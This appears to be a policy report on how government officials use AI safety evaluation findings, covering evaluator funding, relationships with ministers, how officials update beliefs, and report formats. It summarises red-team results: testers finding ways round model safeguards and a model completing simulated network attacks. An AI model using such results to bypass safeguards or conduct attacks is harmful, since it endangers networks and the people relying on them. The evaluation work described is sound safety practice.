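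Officials have good reason to ask who funds an evaluation team, because an AI testing organisation has concealed a funder before. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with some funding from OpenAI. Their agreement prevented Epoch from disclosing this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score of 25.2%. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems did not know about the funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and answers, though it had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch withheld some problems for independent testing, and nobody showed that the score was false. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder to disclose the arrangement.

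Academics can be more independent of both ministers and companies, although some receive grants from government or industry. They usually can't examine a model before its release, so their advice on an urgent finding may come too late. They can still tell an official whether AISI's method was sound, and they lose nothing by saying it wasn't.

A developer knows its own model best and has the most money at stake. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers told Byrne's committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety standards and judge for themselves whether they meet them. A company's statement that its model is safe therefore deserves little weight without outside evidence. An admission that its model attacked another company deserves much more weight, because it exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation. A claim that a new model is dangerously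 capable deserves an intermediate amount of weight, because it may lead to regulation but also advertises the model's power to customers.

Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because AISI, METR and the developers recruit from the same small group of researchers, many of whom were worried about AI before they ran any tests. Haynes and colleagues warned that officials who find experts through personal recommendations tend to hear from people who think alike. An official who wants an independent second opinion should look for someone with different funders and a different professional background, and give that person enough access to the evidence to challenge the findings.

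## Do sustained contact and longer relationships make officials use findings more?

Contact with researchers can lead more lawmakers to cite research in their bills, according to a randomised trial in the US Congress. The trial ran for about six months, so it can't show whether officials make more use of findings from people they have known for years. Andy Burnham had been Prime Minister for only four months when he took up AISI's advice in November 2026, which suggests that ministers don't need to know evaluators for long before acting on their advice.

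Relationships came up more often than any other factor in the 2014 review of evidence use, but the word covers at least four things: how often officials and evaluators meet, how long they have known each other, whether the evaluators work inside government, and whether they answer officials' questions or report whatever they think is important.

Long relationships, frequent contact and answering officials' questions don't always go together. A professor who has known a minister for twenty years may see her only once a year, and an AISI researcher who works two floors below her may never get a question from her. If frequent meetings help most, AISI should brief ministers every month. If the length of the relationship matters more, it should keep the same people in the same posts. If answering questions matters most, it should find out what officials have to decide before it designs its tests.

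### The trial in Congress

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on child and family policy in which 96 congressional offices were randomly divided into two groups in 2019. In the first group, a trained policy associate met each office's staff and asked about the legislator's priorities and the evidence they needed. The organisers matched the office with a team of researchers, whom they had trained to work with legislators, and arranged meetings. Staff could then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or help wording a bill. The control offices received research-based resources that were already public.

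Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of these contained language about research. Compared with the control group, 23% more of the matched offices introduced at least one bill with research language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial.

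The 23% refers to offices rather than bills, so an office that introduced one bill citing research counted the same as one that introduced ten. However, *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* (Scott, 2024), by one of the trial's designers, later described the result as 23% more bills. About 65% of all the offices introduced at least one such bill. If the groups were of equal size, roughly 72% of matched offices did so, compared with 58% of the others, or 77% compared with 54% if the researchers meant percentage points.

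The researchers also surveyed the offices' staff. Those in matched offices valued research 7% more as a way of understanding problems (conceptual use). The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they valued research for shaping policy directly or for defending a position. Staff in matched offices rated their own attitudes after receiving free help, so politeness may explain some of the 7% difference.

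Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than interviews about what helps. But applying it to AI evaluations takes some guesswork. Most of the people surveyed were legislative assistants and other staff, whose jobs are closer to those of British civil servants or advisers than ministers. They also worked on family policy, where a good study stays useful for much longer than a test of one AI model.

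The trial also tested several things at once. Matched offices had more contact with researchers, got answers to their own questions and had an organiser who chose the right experts for them. In an announcement by Penn State, his university, Crowley said that the study had examined "rapid responses to their specific questions". Yet in the paper, he and his colleagues suggest that the programme encouraged open discussion more than answers to specific questions, and that this is why staff did not come to value research more for direct decisions. The trial can't show which description is right, because it had no third group of offices with just as many meetings but no say over the subject.

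### Why research language is a weak measure

Referring to research doesn't necessarily make a bill better. The coders looked for references to scientific evidence, statistics and experiments, but they also counted calls for new studies. A bill to fund research into child poverty would therefore count, even if its sponsor wanted to put off spending on poor families, and so would a bill that relied on one bad study. A bill based on good evidence would not count if its text never mentioned the evidence. The researchers counted bills when legislators introduced them, and Congress passes only a small share of those.

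Legislators have reasons to use evidence language for show. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, Issues in Science and Technology) reports that the share of bills using some evidence language rose from 59% in 1993 to 70% in 2017, and that federal behavioural health bills that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. The citations may not be the cause, since careful legislators may both write better bills and cite more research. But staff who believe the language helps a bill pass have good reason to add it after the legislator has chosen the policy, which would be symbolic use.

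Long, Green and colleagues, who were members of the trial team, wrote in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that tools for measuring research use were still emerging and that the coding of bills might vary with its purpose. A British equivalent would be to count how often AI bills mention AISI. This would show that drafters had heard of AISI, but someone would still have to check whether the bills' rules addressed the weaknesses AISI had found.

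### How much does length matter?

Crowley and colleagues hoped that offices would keep calling their researchers with new questions, but they measured only the early results. All the matched offices had known their researchers for a few months at most, so the trial did not test whether a longer relationship by itself makes officials use findings more.

The same article by Crowley and Scott describes an earlier, longer experiment on PROSPER, a programme that formed partnerships of school staff, police, parents and other community leaders to reduce drug use among young people. The researchers tracked more than 400 leaders for five years. Those in the partnerships were twice as likely as the control group to identify a programme backed by evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly.

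PROSPER shows that a long partnership can improve what people know, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of frequency, because the leaders in the programme had both more years of contact and more meetings than the control group. To test length alone, researchers could give two groups of officials the same number of briefings, with the same evaluator throughout in one group and a new evaluator each time in the other. Comparing old and new relationships without an experiment would be misleading. Officials drop researchers who aren't useful to them, so the relationships that last would look productive even if time hadn't improved them.

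Longer relationships could plausibly make officials use findings more. An official who has worked with a tester for three years has seen which of her warnings came true, and may take her call more seriously when a result is urgent. The tester also knows which decisions he can make. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said the speed of AI compared with governments kept her up at night. If results arrive faster than officials can get to know the testers, having met them beforehand helps. But an official who has trusted a tester for years may also stop checking her work.

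### Brokers, fellows and secondees

Policy associates in the Congress trial acted as knowledge brokers, people who carry questions and answers between researchers and officials. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which organisers matched researchers with ten congressional offices and received 79 requests for evidence, about eight per office, including briefs, speakers and policy analysis. The pilot suggests that staff have more questions than they would otherwise take to a researcher, but it can't show that the answers changed any policy.

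Contact also seems to need someone to maintain it. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 226 researchers as well as the offices. Researchers who received only ordinary training materials became significantly less involved in policy during the trial, while involvement did not fall significantly among those who had the programme's support. A broker at AISI could do similar work, taking a health official's question to a biologist one month and to a cyber specialist the next, so that the official would keep the same contact even when the experts changed.

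Fellowships and secondments place an expert inside an official's team, where she can hear about a decision before anyone thinks to ask for research. Their main limitation is scale, as Crowley and Scott note that American programmes that place scientists full-time with policymakers take only a handful each year. Their own matching service reaches more people, though Scott calls such partnerships time-consuming. The same team found that even emailing fact sheets to state legislators led them to mention research more often.

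Some legislators would rather consult a separate body. The California legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* unanimously thought creating and expanding independent research agencies would do most to increase the use of evidence in health policy. They also supported fellowships, joint workshops and closer links with universities, partly to reduce their reliance on lobbyists. These are opinions about what would work, so they are weaker evidence than the trial. Still, they suggest evaluators may be able to answer officials' questions without joining their staff.

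AISI can also exchange staff with the Australian AI Safety Institute under a May 2026 agreement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. These exchanges could improve the two teams' tests, but they would do less to bring the results to officials than sending a tester to the Home Office would.

### AISI's ties to government

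The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now closer to the Prime Minister within government. In July 2026 Burnham broke up its parent department, DSIT, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which helps the Prime Minister run the government, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still named DSIT in November, but its page on the government's website lists it under the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce and a Prime Ministerial adviser on AI.

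Some of AISI's most useful ties may be at the working level. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced a team that would study the criminal use of AI jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's subjects was the making of child sexual abuse images. The government was already outlawing AI tools designed for that purpose, so the Home Office had both a question and a law to which the answers could apply. Civil servants in such a team can also talk to testers during a study instead of waiting for a report.

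Leung was AISI's most direct link to Downing Street. Keir Starmer appointed her as his AI adviser in August 2025, and she divided her time between Number 10 and AISI. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said she would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Her job included helping Britain benefit from AI and preparing for its effects. She could take results to Starmer and bring his questions back to the testers.

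Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet, a first for the post. In September Burnham said this had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within Government", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. He was judging his own decision, but attending Cabinet does let Narayan raise an AISI finding with the ministers for health, defence and the Treasury in the same meeting.

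### What survived the change of prime minister

Britain has had three prime ministers since Rishi Sunak launched AISI in November 2023. The latest change of prime minister replaced many of the people AISI had worked with, but its main minister stayed.

| | June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| AISI's place in government | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
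| Technology Secretary | Liz Kendall | No such post |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister | Kanishka Narayan, attending Cabinet |
| AISI's director | Adam Beaumont, on an interim basis | Henry de Zoete |

Kendall signed the open letter about AISI's Mythos finding in April. Burnham removed her three months later, The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, and she took with her whatever she had learned about judging AISI's results. Narayan had held the AI brief since September 2025, so he could tell new colleagues what AISI did and which of its earlier warnings had proved right.

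A new minister can also rely on an institution's existing reputation. Burnham could learn from AISI's published record, civil servants and Narayan that its testers had examined dozens of models, without spending three years with them himself. How long an evaluation team has existed may therefore matter even if the minister has only just met its director.

Burnham's case also shows that working near a leader is not always enough to make AI one of his priorities. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office within days of his arrival, yet commentators date his serious interest in AI to late November, after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter. Four months of contact may have prepared him to accept the advice, or he might have acted just as quickly if the attack had happened on his first day. Nobody outside government knows how often he met AISI's staff during those months.

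Moving an institute around also has drawbacks. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that the reorganisation broke up a department just as it was starting to work well. DSIT's responsibilities went to three parts of government, and Narayan now divides his time between two of them. An AISI researcher who once dealt with one department on AI and online safety may now have to find new contacts in several. Dunlop adds that the government's digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was based in the Cabinet Office.

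Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Industry estimates cited in the article suggest the reorganisation could lose up to six months, though they were made in the first days after the announcement, before anyone could measure the delay. Downing Street justified the change by arguing that technology belongs with the departments responsible for economic growth. In AISI's case, a separate argument is that the Cabinet Office can bring departments together on a risk that affects all of them. The new Cabinet committee on AI should help with that, though a future prime minister could abolish it.

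### The costs of closeness

Evaluators who depend on a minister's goodwill may soften a finding before she sees it, perhaps without being told to. A tester who knows the minister has just announced a partnership with a developer might move that developer's worst result from the summary to page 30. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this, but outsiders can't rule it out, just as they can't rule out pressure from developers.

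Departments can also change the emphasis of a finding without altering the numbers. When AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that safeguards were improving. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. The department also said that the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed. Both statements were accurate, but an official who read only about the improvement would probably feel more reassured than one who read only about the remaining vulnerability.

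In the same announcement, Leung, identified as both the Prime Minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence of its kind from a government body. The two jobs gave Starmer an adviser who understood the tests in detail. But they also meant that the person best placed to warn him about weaknesses in AISI's work was partly responsible for it. A prime minister in that position needs someone outside AISI who can question its findings.

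Working closely with one government may also make AISI less useful to the next. Scott warns that scientists who promote a partisan agenda can damage their credibility with politicians. AISI is not campaigning for Labour, but Burnham has built an international plan around its advice, and his opponents may start to treat its findings as part of that plan. In September he invited members of all parties to join the discussion about AI. AISI could also brief opposition politicians on the tests, but the Commons committee waited almost two months for a firm reply from AISI and may doubt that such briefings are a priority.

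The arrangement also depends on very few people. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, left in July 2025 for personal reasons, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). A letter published by UK Parliament later expressed concern about Clifford's appointment to "a global lobbying role". Advisers who leave take their knowledge of government with them, and a company may want to hire them for it.

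A Politico journalist quoted by The Week called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". That was partly a joke, but if he changed jobs, AISI might have to explain its work to ministers from scratch. AISI could reduce this risk by working regularly with permanent civil servants in several departments and keeping a written record of what it has told them. A new minister could then ask officials who already know what the earlier tests found.

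## How do officials change their beliefs when they are shown test results?

Officials who see a new research result typically move their own estimate between a third and a half of the way towards it. They respond to the size and precision of a study less than they should, and some ignore the result. This evidence comes from experiments on education and violence prevention, in which officials gave estimates before and after seeing research. None of the experiments involved AI, so applying their findings to AI evaluations is an extrapolation.

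### How far a result should move an estimate

A minister who attends her first AISI briefing already has some idea of what AI models can do. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior. Under Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, how far a new result should move her estimate depends on how sure she was beforehand and how much evidence the result provides.

Suppose an official expects a new model to succeed in 10% of its attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and she is about as confident as if she had already seen one success in ten attempts. Testers then report three successes in ten new attempts. That makes four successes in 20 overall, so her new estimate should be 20%, halfway between her original estimate and the test result.

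If the testers had instead reported 30 successes in 100 attempts, her estimate should rise to 28%, close to the measured 30%. But if she had been much surer of her starting estimate, as though she had already seen nine successes in 90 attempts, three successes in ten should raise it only to 12%. Two reasonable officials can therefore disagree after seeing the same result if one was surer than the other at the start.

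Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use a version of this rule:

new estimate = prior + weight × (result − prior)

The weight is 0 if an official ignores the result and 1 if she adopts it outright. In the first example the weight is 0.5, because 10% + 0.5 × (30% − 10%) = 20%. Researchers can work out the weight by asking an official for an estimate before and after she sees a result.

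Choosing a prior is harder for AI than for a school programme, because each test usually concerns a new model. AISI estimated in 2026 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every few months. An official who relies on last year's scores will start with too low an estimate of a new model's abilities, and if she is also too sure of those scores, she will revise her estimate too little when she sees the new results.

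### How far officials actually move

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors. They asked each official how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their municipality. They then offered the result of one of four real trials and asked again. On average, officials put about a third of the weight on the trial result and the rest on their first estimate.

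Few officials behaved like the average, though. About 28% did not change their estimate at all, 15% moved away from the result, and 13% moved past it. Rounding explains some of this, because officials could answer only in fairly large steps.

The officials wanted the evidence. The researchers gave each of them 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them spend tickets to learn what a trial had found. On average, they were willing to spend 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% offered some. However, they were not spending municipal money, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

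American education officials gave research a similar weight on a more divisive subject, charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked 2,079 state and local officials to predict how much these schools would raise maths scores in a poor urban district. Officials who then saw an estimate by researchers gave it 35.5% of the weight in their revised predictions, while those who saw a forecast by fellow officials gave it 24.8%.

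### Do officials notice how precise a result is?

Vivalt and Coville tested this with 400 people recruited mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly mid-level staff in ministries and government agencies, and the rest were aid workers and researchers. None were ministers, but Vivalt and Coville point out that senior officials often rely on briefings from people like these.

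Participants estimated how much cash payments to families, or free school meals, would raise school enrolment. They then saw two made-up results, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none at all. Participants should have given much less weight to results with wide intervals. They seem to have reduced it too little, although only one of the three main comparisons was statistically significant.

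The Brazilian experiment supports the same conclusion. A trial in Colombia had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Hjort and colleagues calculated that, relative to their prior beliefs, officials should have given the Colombian trial about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, but the officials gave it 1.8 times as much. They may have trusted the small trial too much, the large one too little, or both.

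Officials take some account of uncertainty. In another part of the workshop experiment, 308 participants divided a small amount of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide intervals put 8.4 percentage points less of the money into cash payments. Vivalt and Coville estimate that the reduction would have been 14.5 points if participants had read the intervals correctly.

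Part of the problem may be that confidence intervals are hard to understand. In a follow-up with 877 online workers rather than officials, participants offered more for a study with a 99% interval than for an equally precise study with a 95% interval. They responded more sensibly when they saw the number of people in the study.

Nakajima's officials were also 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study as a guide to policy when it covered 2,000 pupils instead of 500. But on average they did not prefer experiments to simple comparisons of pupils at different schools, even though experiments are better at showing what caused a difference. If officials judge AI evaluations the same way, they might be more impressed by a model's answers to 1,000 questions than by a small trial that compares novices with and without the model, even when the trial is more relevant to their decision.

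The results of a Colombian experiment are more hopeful but less certain. In *Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence*, Hoyos, Perez-Vincent and colleagues (2026) asked 113 municipal officials to rate six programmes to reduce partner violence against women. Each official received information on only two of the programmes, which were marked as either shown to work or having inconclusive evidence. The information raised the officials' expected reduction in violence by 4.8 percentage points for programmes with strong evidence and by less than one point for the others. This difference is encouraging, but with so few officials it could easily be due to chance. The participants were also volunteers from only about 9% of Colombia's municipalities.

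Their starting estimates show why the quality of evidence matters. Before receiving any information, they expected follow-up visits by social workers to reduce the violence most, by 75%, but the evidence for those visits was inconclusive.

### Local experts and local evidence

Officials may give a local expert's recommendation more weight than a large difference in measured results. Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept a programme whose estimated effect was 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. They also preferred a programme with local evidence unless one tested in another region had an effect at least 5.8 points larger.

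Five points is a lot in this field. Vivalt had earlier collected 36 estimates of how much cash payments raise enrolment, and those between 0 and 10 points averaged 4.4. The policymakers therefore gave more weight to the expert's recommendation than to the whole effect of a typical programme. This may have been rational, since a local expert might know that a district has no staff to run the programme.

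The evidence is mixed on whether officials prefer studies from places like their own. Officials in Nakajima's study preferred research from places with poverty rates similar to their own. Brazilian officials in Hjort's study gave no more weight to trials in Colombia and Jamaica than to trials in the United States. None of the trials they could choose was from Brazil, so they may still have preferred one from their own country.

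A British minister's equivalent of a local expert might be a departmental scientific adviser who knows how hospitals run their computers. If the minister thinks like these policymakers, that adviser's view of an AISI test could affect her more than whether the model succeeded in 30% or 40% of attempts. Her trust in the adviser would then matter as much as her trust in the testers.

### Do new beliefs last and lead to action?

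An estimate presented without explanation seems to lose influence quickly. When Nakajima surveyed the American officials again after six weeks, those who had seen only the researchers' estimate gave it just 7.2% of the weight. Those who had also read a short, plain explanation of the method, which compares applicants who won a charter school's admission lottery with those who lost, still gave it 20.2%. The two groups had reacted almost identically at first, so how convinced officials seem in a briefing is a poor guide to what they will believe a month later.

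Even the lasting change in belief did not affect what the American officials recommended. When Nakajima asked them to rank priorities for their own education agencies, those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools no higher than those who had not. They may have accepted that charter schools raise scores and still thought other problems were more urgent.

In Colombia, the information made officials slightly more willing to adopt a programme, by 0.15 points on a four-point scale. The effect was clearest among officials who also received instructions for running it. Hoyos and colleagues could not measure whether any municipality then adopted one.

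Hjort and colleagues measured adoption in a second experiment with the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities. They randomly invited some mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was doing so by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, which implies an average rise of about four points among all those invited.

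This is strong evidence that research can change what governments do, though the session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that tax collection was a problem. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor could order them without a new law. They are much more like a minister's letter warning companies about cyberattacks than a law restricting frontier AI models.

### Good news and motivated reasoning

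Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to believe. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, each participant saw a result either two percentage points better or two points worse than they had expected. Seeing the better result roughly doubled the odds that participants gave it more than half the weight when updating their beliefs. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers counted only people whose weights fell between 0 and 1.

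This, together with the weak response to confidence intervals, could have a lasting effect. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after reading six studies of cash payments, a typical participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, when the evidence and her prior justified 4.1. The range she thought likely would also be about a third too narrow. Researchers showed much the same biases as policymakers, so the writers of evaluation reports may misjudge evidence in the same ways as their readers.

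Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news among Brazilian officials and did not find it. The larger trials they showed officials happened to report smaller effects, so bad news often came from the studies that officials trusted most, which could have hidden such a preference. When the researchers examined large and small trials separately, they still found no clear preference, but the result for large trials was imprecise. The findings could also differ because the Brazilian officials saw real results and many of them were elected, while Vivalt and Coville used invented results and surveyed mostly staff.

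They also checked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports an existing belief and resist evidence against it. If anything, the Brazilian officials gave less weight to results that moved their estimates further in the direction they already leaned. Nakajima cites a 2021 study by Lee that found elected American officials listened to experts even on controversial subjects such as needle exchanges and rent control.

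These results are encouraging, but they don't show that politicians are free of motivated reasoning. A Brazilian mayor lost nothing by privately lowering her estimate of a childhood programme's effect, whereas a minister who has just told Parliament that voluntary testing works would have much more to lose by accepting evidence that it has failed.

### What ten attempts at a cyberattack can show

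In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10. The table shows how much an official could infer from these and some other possible results. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a type of confidence interval that works fairly well for small samples.

| Result | Likely range for the true success rate | Does it show that the model can finish? |
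|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 28% | No |
| 1 in 10 | 2% to 40% | Yes |
| 3 in 10 | 11% to 60% | Yes |
| 6 in 10 | 31% to 83% | Yes |
| 30 in 100 | 22% to 40% | Yes |

The Wilson method roughly amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the results. For 3 successes in 10, the range is centered on about 36% and extends almost 25 points either side. A more cautious method widens it to between 7% and 65%.

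The ranges for 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 overlap from 31% to 60%, so the two versions could be equally capable. A direct comparison is also inconclusive, because if two equally capable versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but an official should not tell a minister that the model's success rate has doubled.

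One success is enough to show that the model can finish the attack, provided the testers ran the test properly. Repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

The exact rate also matters less if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time at a 30% success rate, and 99% of the time at a 60% rate. An official who dismisses 3 successes in 10 trials because the sample is small would therefore make as serious a mistake as one who treats 30% as a precise measurement.

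The same success should change officials' beliefs about defended networks much less, because AISI's test network had no active defenders. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could successfully attack a well-defended network. A model with that ability would almost certainly pass AISI's easier test, but suppose a model without it would still pass half the time. By Bayes' theorem, a pass should then raise her estimate to about 33%, so she could still reasonably expect the model to fail against a well-defended network.

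### Good news and bad news about AI

It is hard to predict how a preference for good news would affect officials who read AI evaluations, because the same score can be both good and bad news. A model that finds software flaws unusually well could help criminals break into hospital computers, but could also help hospitals fix the flaws first. A minister trying to attract AI companies may welcome evidence that the models are powerful and prefer not to hear that their safeguards are weak. A security official asking for a larger budget may find evidence of weak safeguards useful.

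Vivalt and Coville's experiment also leaves open whether participants gave more weight to good news or to higher numbers, because a higher number always meant that more children would go to school. A minister who fears cyberattacks may react too little to a high success rate if people give more weight to good news, or too much if they give more weight to higher numbers.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using two AI tests, one where a higher number means more danger and one where it means less. The first would measure how often a model completes a cyberattack, and the second would measure how many hours testers need to break its safeguards. Researchers would ask officials beforehand to estimate the results and say which results they hoped for, then randomly show them numbers above or below their estimates.

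## What form of report do officials read and act on?

Short summaries can help readers form a view on a subject they had no opinion about, and can lead politicians to mention research more often. They rarely change existing opinions. This evidence comes from two randomised trials, one on farming projects and one on Covid-19, and neither involved AI evaluations. The wording of a finding can also change as it passes from testers to ministers. In 2026, one of AISI's most widely repeated results lost nearly all its conditions before it reached business leaders.

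### Six ways to report a finding

Evaluation teams can report a finding in at least six forms. The times in the table assume that the tests are finished, and those for briefings, demonstrations and letters are rough estimates.

| Form | Main readers | What it usually leaves out | How soon it can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Other testers, scientific advisers | What officials could do about the result | Weeks or months |
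| Short public post | Civil servants, journalists, companies | Dangerous details, full data | Days |
| Periodic trends report | Many departments, the public | The newest models, comparisons between companies | Months |
| Closed briefing | Ministers, security officials | A public record that others can check | Hours or days |
| Live demonstration | Ministers, legislators | How often the behaviour occurs | Weeks, if testers have to build it |
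| Direct letter | The minister or prime minister | Most of the methods | Days |

Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published the results of two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers subjects from chemistry to people's emotional reliance on chatbots. One chart shows that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, and that by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.

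A trend like that is more useful to a minister planning several years of spending than to one responding to a model released last week. AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast or as a comparison of particular models. The report covered models released up to October 2025 and came out on 18 December, so it missed about seven weeks of releases. By contrast, AISI's post on Mythos came out in time for the ministers' letter to business.

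A closed briefing can be faster still, and the official can ask questions. But she can't easily quote it in Parliament, and an outside expert can't check what the testers told her.

### Do policy briefs change beliefs?

*Do policy briefs change beliefs?*, by the World Bank economist David Evans, discusses an experiment that tested whether short, plain summaries for policymakers make any difference. Almost every research proposal Evans had read or written promised such a summary.

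For *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) emailed more than 75,000 people, mostly from development mailing lists. Only 807, about 1%, completed the first survey. Of those respondents, 60% worked for aid organisations or charities and 20% were academics, so few can have been government officials.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first received a three-page brief on whether farming projects, such as home gardens, improve children's nutrition. The second received the same brief with an opinion piece by a named expert, and the third received both texts with the opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth, a control group, received a brief on another subject.

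Reading the policy brief made people more likely to have an opinion about the strength of the evidence. It changed their beliefs about only one kind of project, biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients). Readers rated the evidence for it slightly lower, and the change came from people who had no opinion beforehand. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), the published version of the study, reports no evidence that the brief changed existing beliefs.

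Evans noticed that the policy implications on the brief's first page mentioned only one project, biofortification. That may be why it was the only project readers changed their beliefs about, though an experiment with one brief can't prove it. An evaluation team that wants officials to remember a limitation would still do well to put it on page one.

The opinion pieces had no clear effect on what readers believed, but they did affect what readers did afterwards. Many people passed the brief on. Beynon and colleagues warn that people can forward a brief they have not read, or act on a message they have misunderstood. For example, a civil servant could send AISI's latest post to the minister's office after reading only the title.

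These results are tentative. Evans reports that about half the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up survey and about 70% by the last, three months later. The brief also made few firm recommendations, because the studies it summarised were few and mostly weak. A brief with a clear and surprising result might have changed more minds.

Surveys of what policymakers want are no more conclusive. In one, 79% of respondents called policy briefs valuable, though critics thought some questions were leading. In another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, people in policy work ranked briefs among the least useful sources and preferred statistics, events and advice from individual experts.

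### Emailing fact sheets to legislators

Scott, Collier and colleagues, who designed the matching trial in Congress, also tested a cheaper method, emailing fact sheets. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), they randomly assigned 3,034 American state legislators on health-related committees to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive none. The programme, known as SCOPE, ran for about a year from spring 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

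Legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails, at a rate of one or two a week. Each was a short message sent in a researcher's name, with a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. The organisers chose topics that other legislative staff had been asking about, such as overdoses and child abuse during the pandemic. They avoided partisan language.

The researchers then searched legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for roughly 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who received the emails wrote an average of 1.59 posts containing these phrases, compared with 1.36 in the control group. After allowing for the many legislators who wrote none, the researchers estimated that the emails led to 24% more of these posts, with a plausible range of 4% to 48%. This amounts to about 789 extra posts over 16 months, or roughly one for every four legislators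 who received the emails.

This was a small effect from up to 75 emails, but emails cost little. The effect also didn't come from the documents alone, because each mailing prompted an average of two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or a request for testimony. Some legislators therefore had both a fact sheet and a researcher to question. The control group received nothing, so the trial can't show whether these carefully chosen emails worked better than an ordinary newsletter would have.

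The researchers also did not check whether the posts were accurate, so their count has much the same weakness as the count of research language in the Congress trial.

The paper also shows how a summary can mislead. An adviser who read only its abstract would think that legislators who received the emails wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new research, but the results show that they wrote 0.31 times as many, which is 69% fewer.

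### The people who write the summaries

Ministers mostly depend on documents that others put together. For *Investigating the trustworthiness of research evidence used to inform public health policy*, Albert, Lalu and Grudniewicz (2025) interviewed 15 people in six countries who write such documents about public health. Most worked for universities, government bodies or think tanks.

The writers distinguished the quality of a study from the trustworthiness of its source. They judged quality by the methods, often with a formal checklist, and trustworthiness largely by the reputation of the journal or database. Most who made the distinction gave priority to quality. But checking methods properly takes time, and some writers had only three months to produce a document. When time was short, they relied more on their own judgement and searched less thoroughly.

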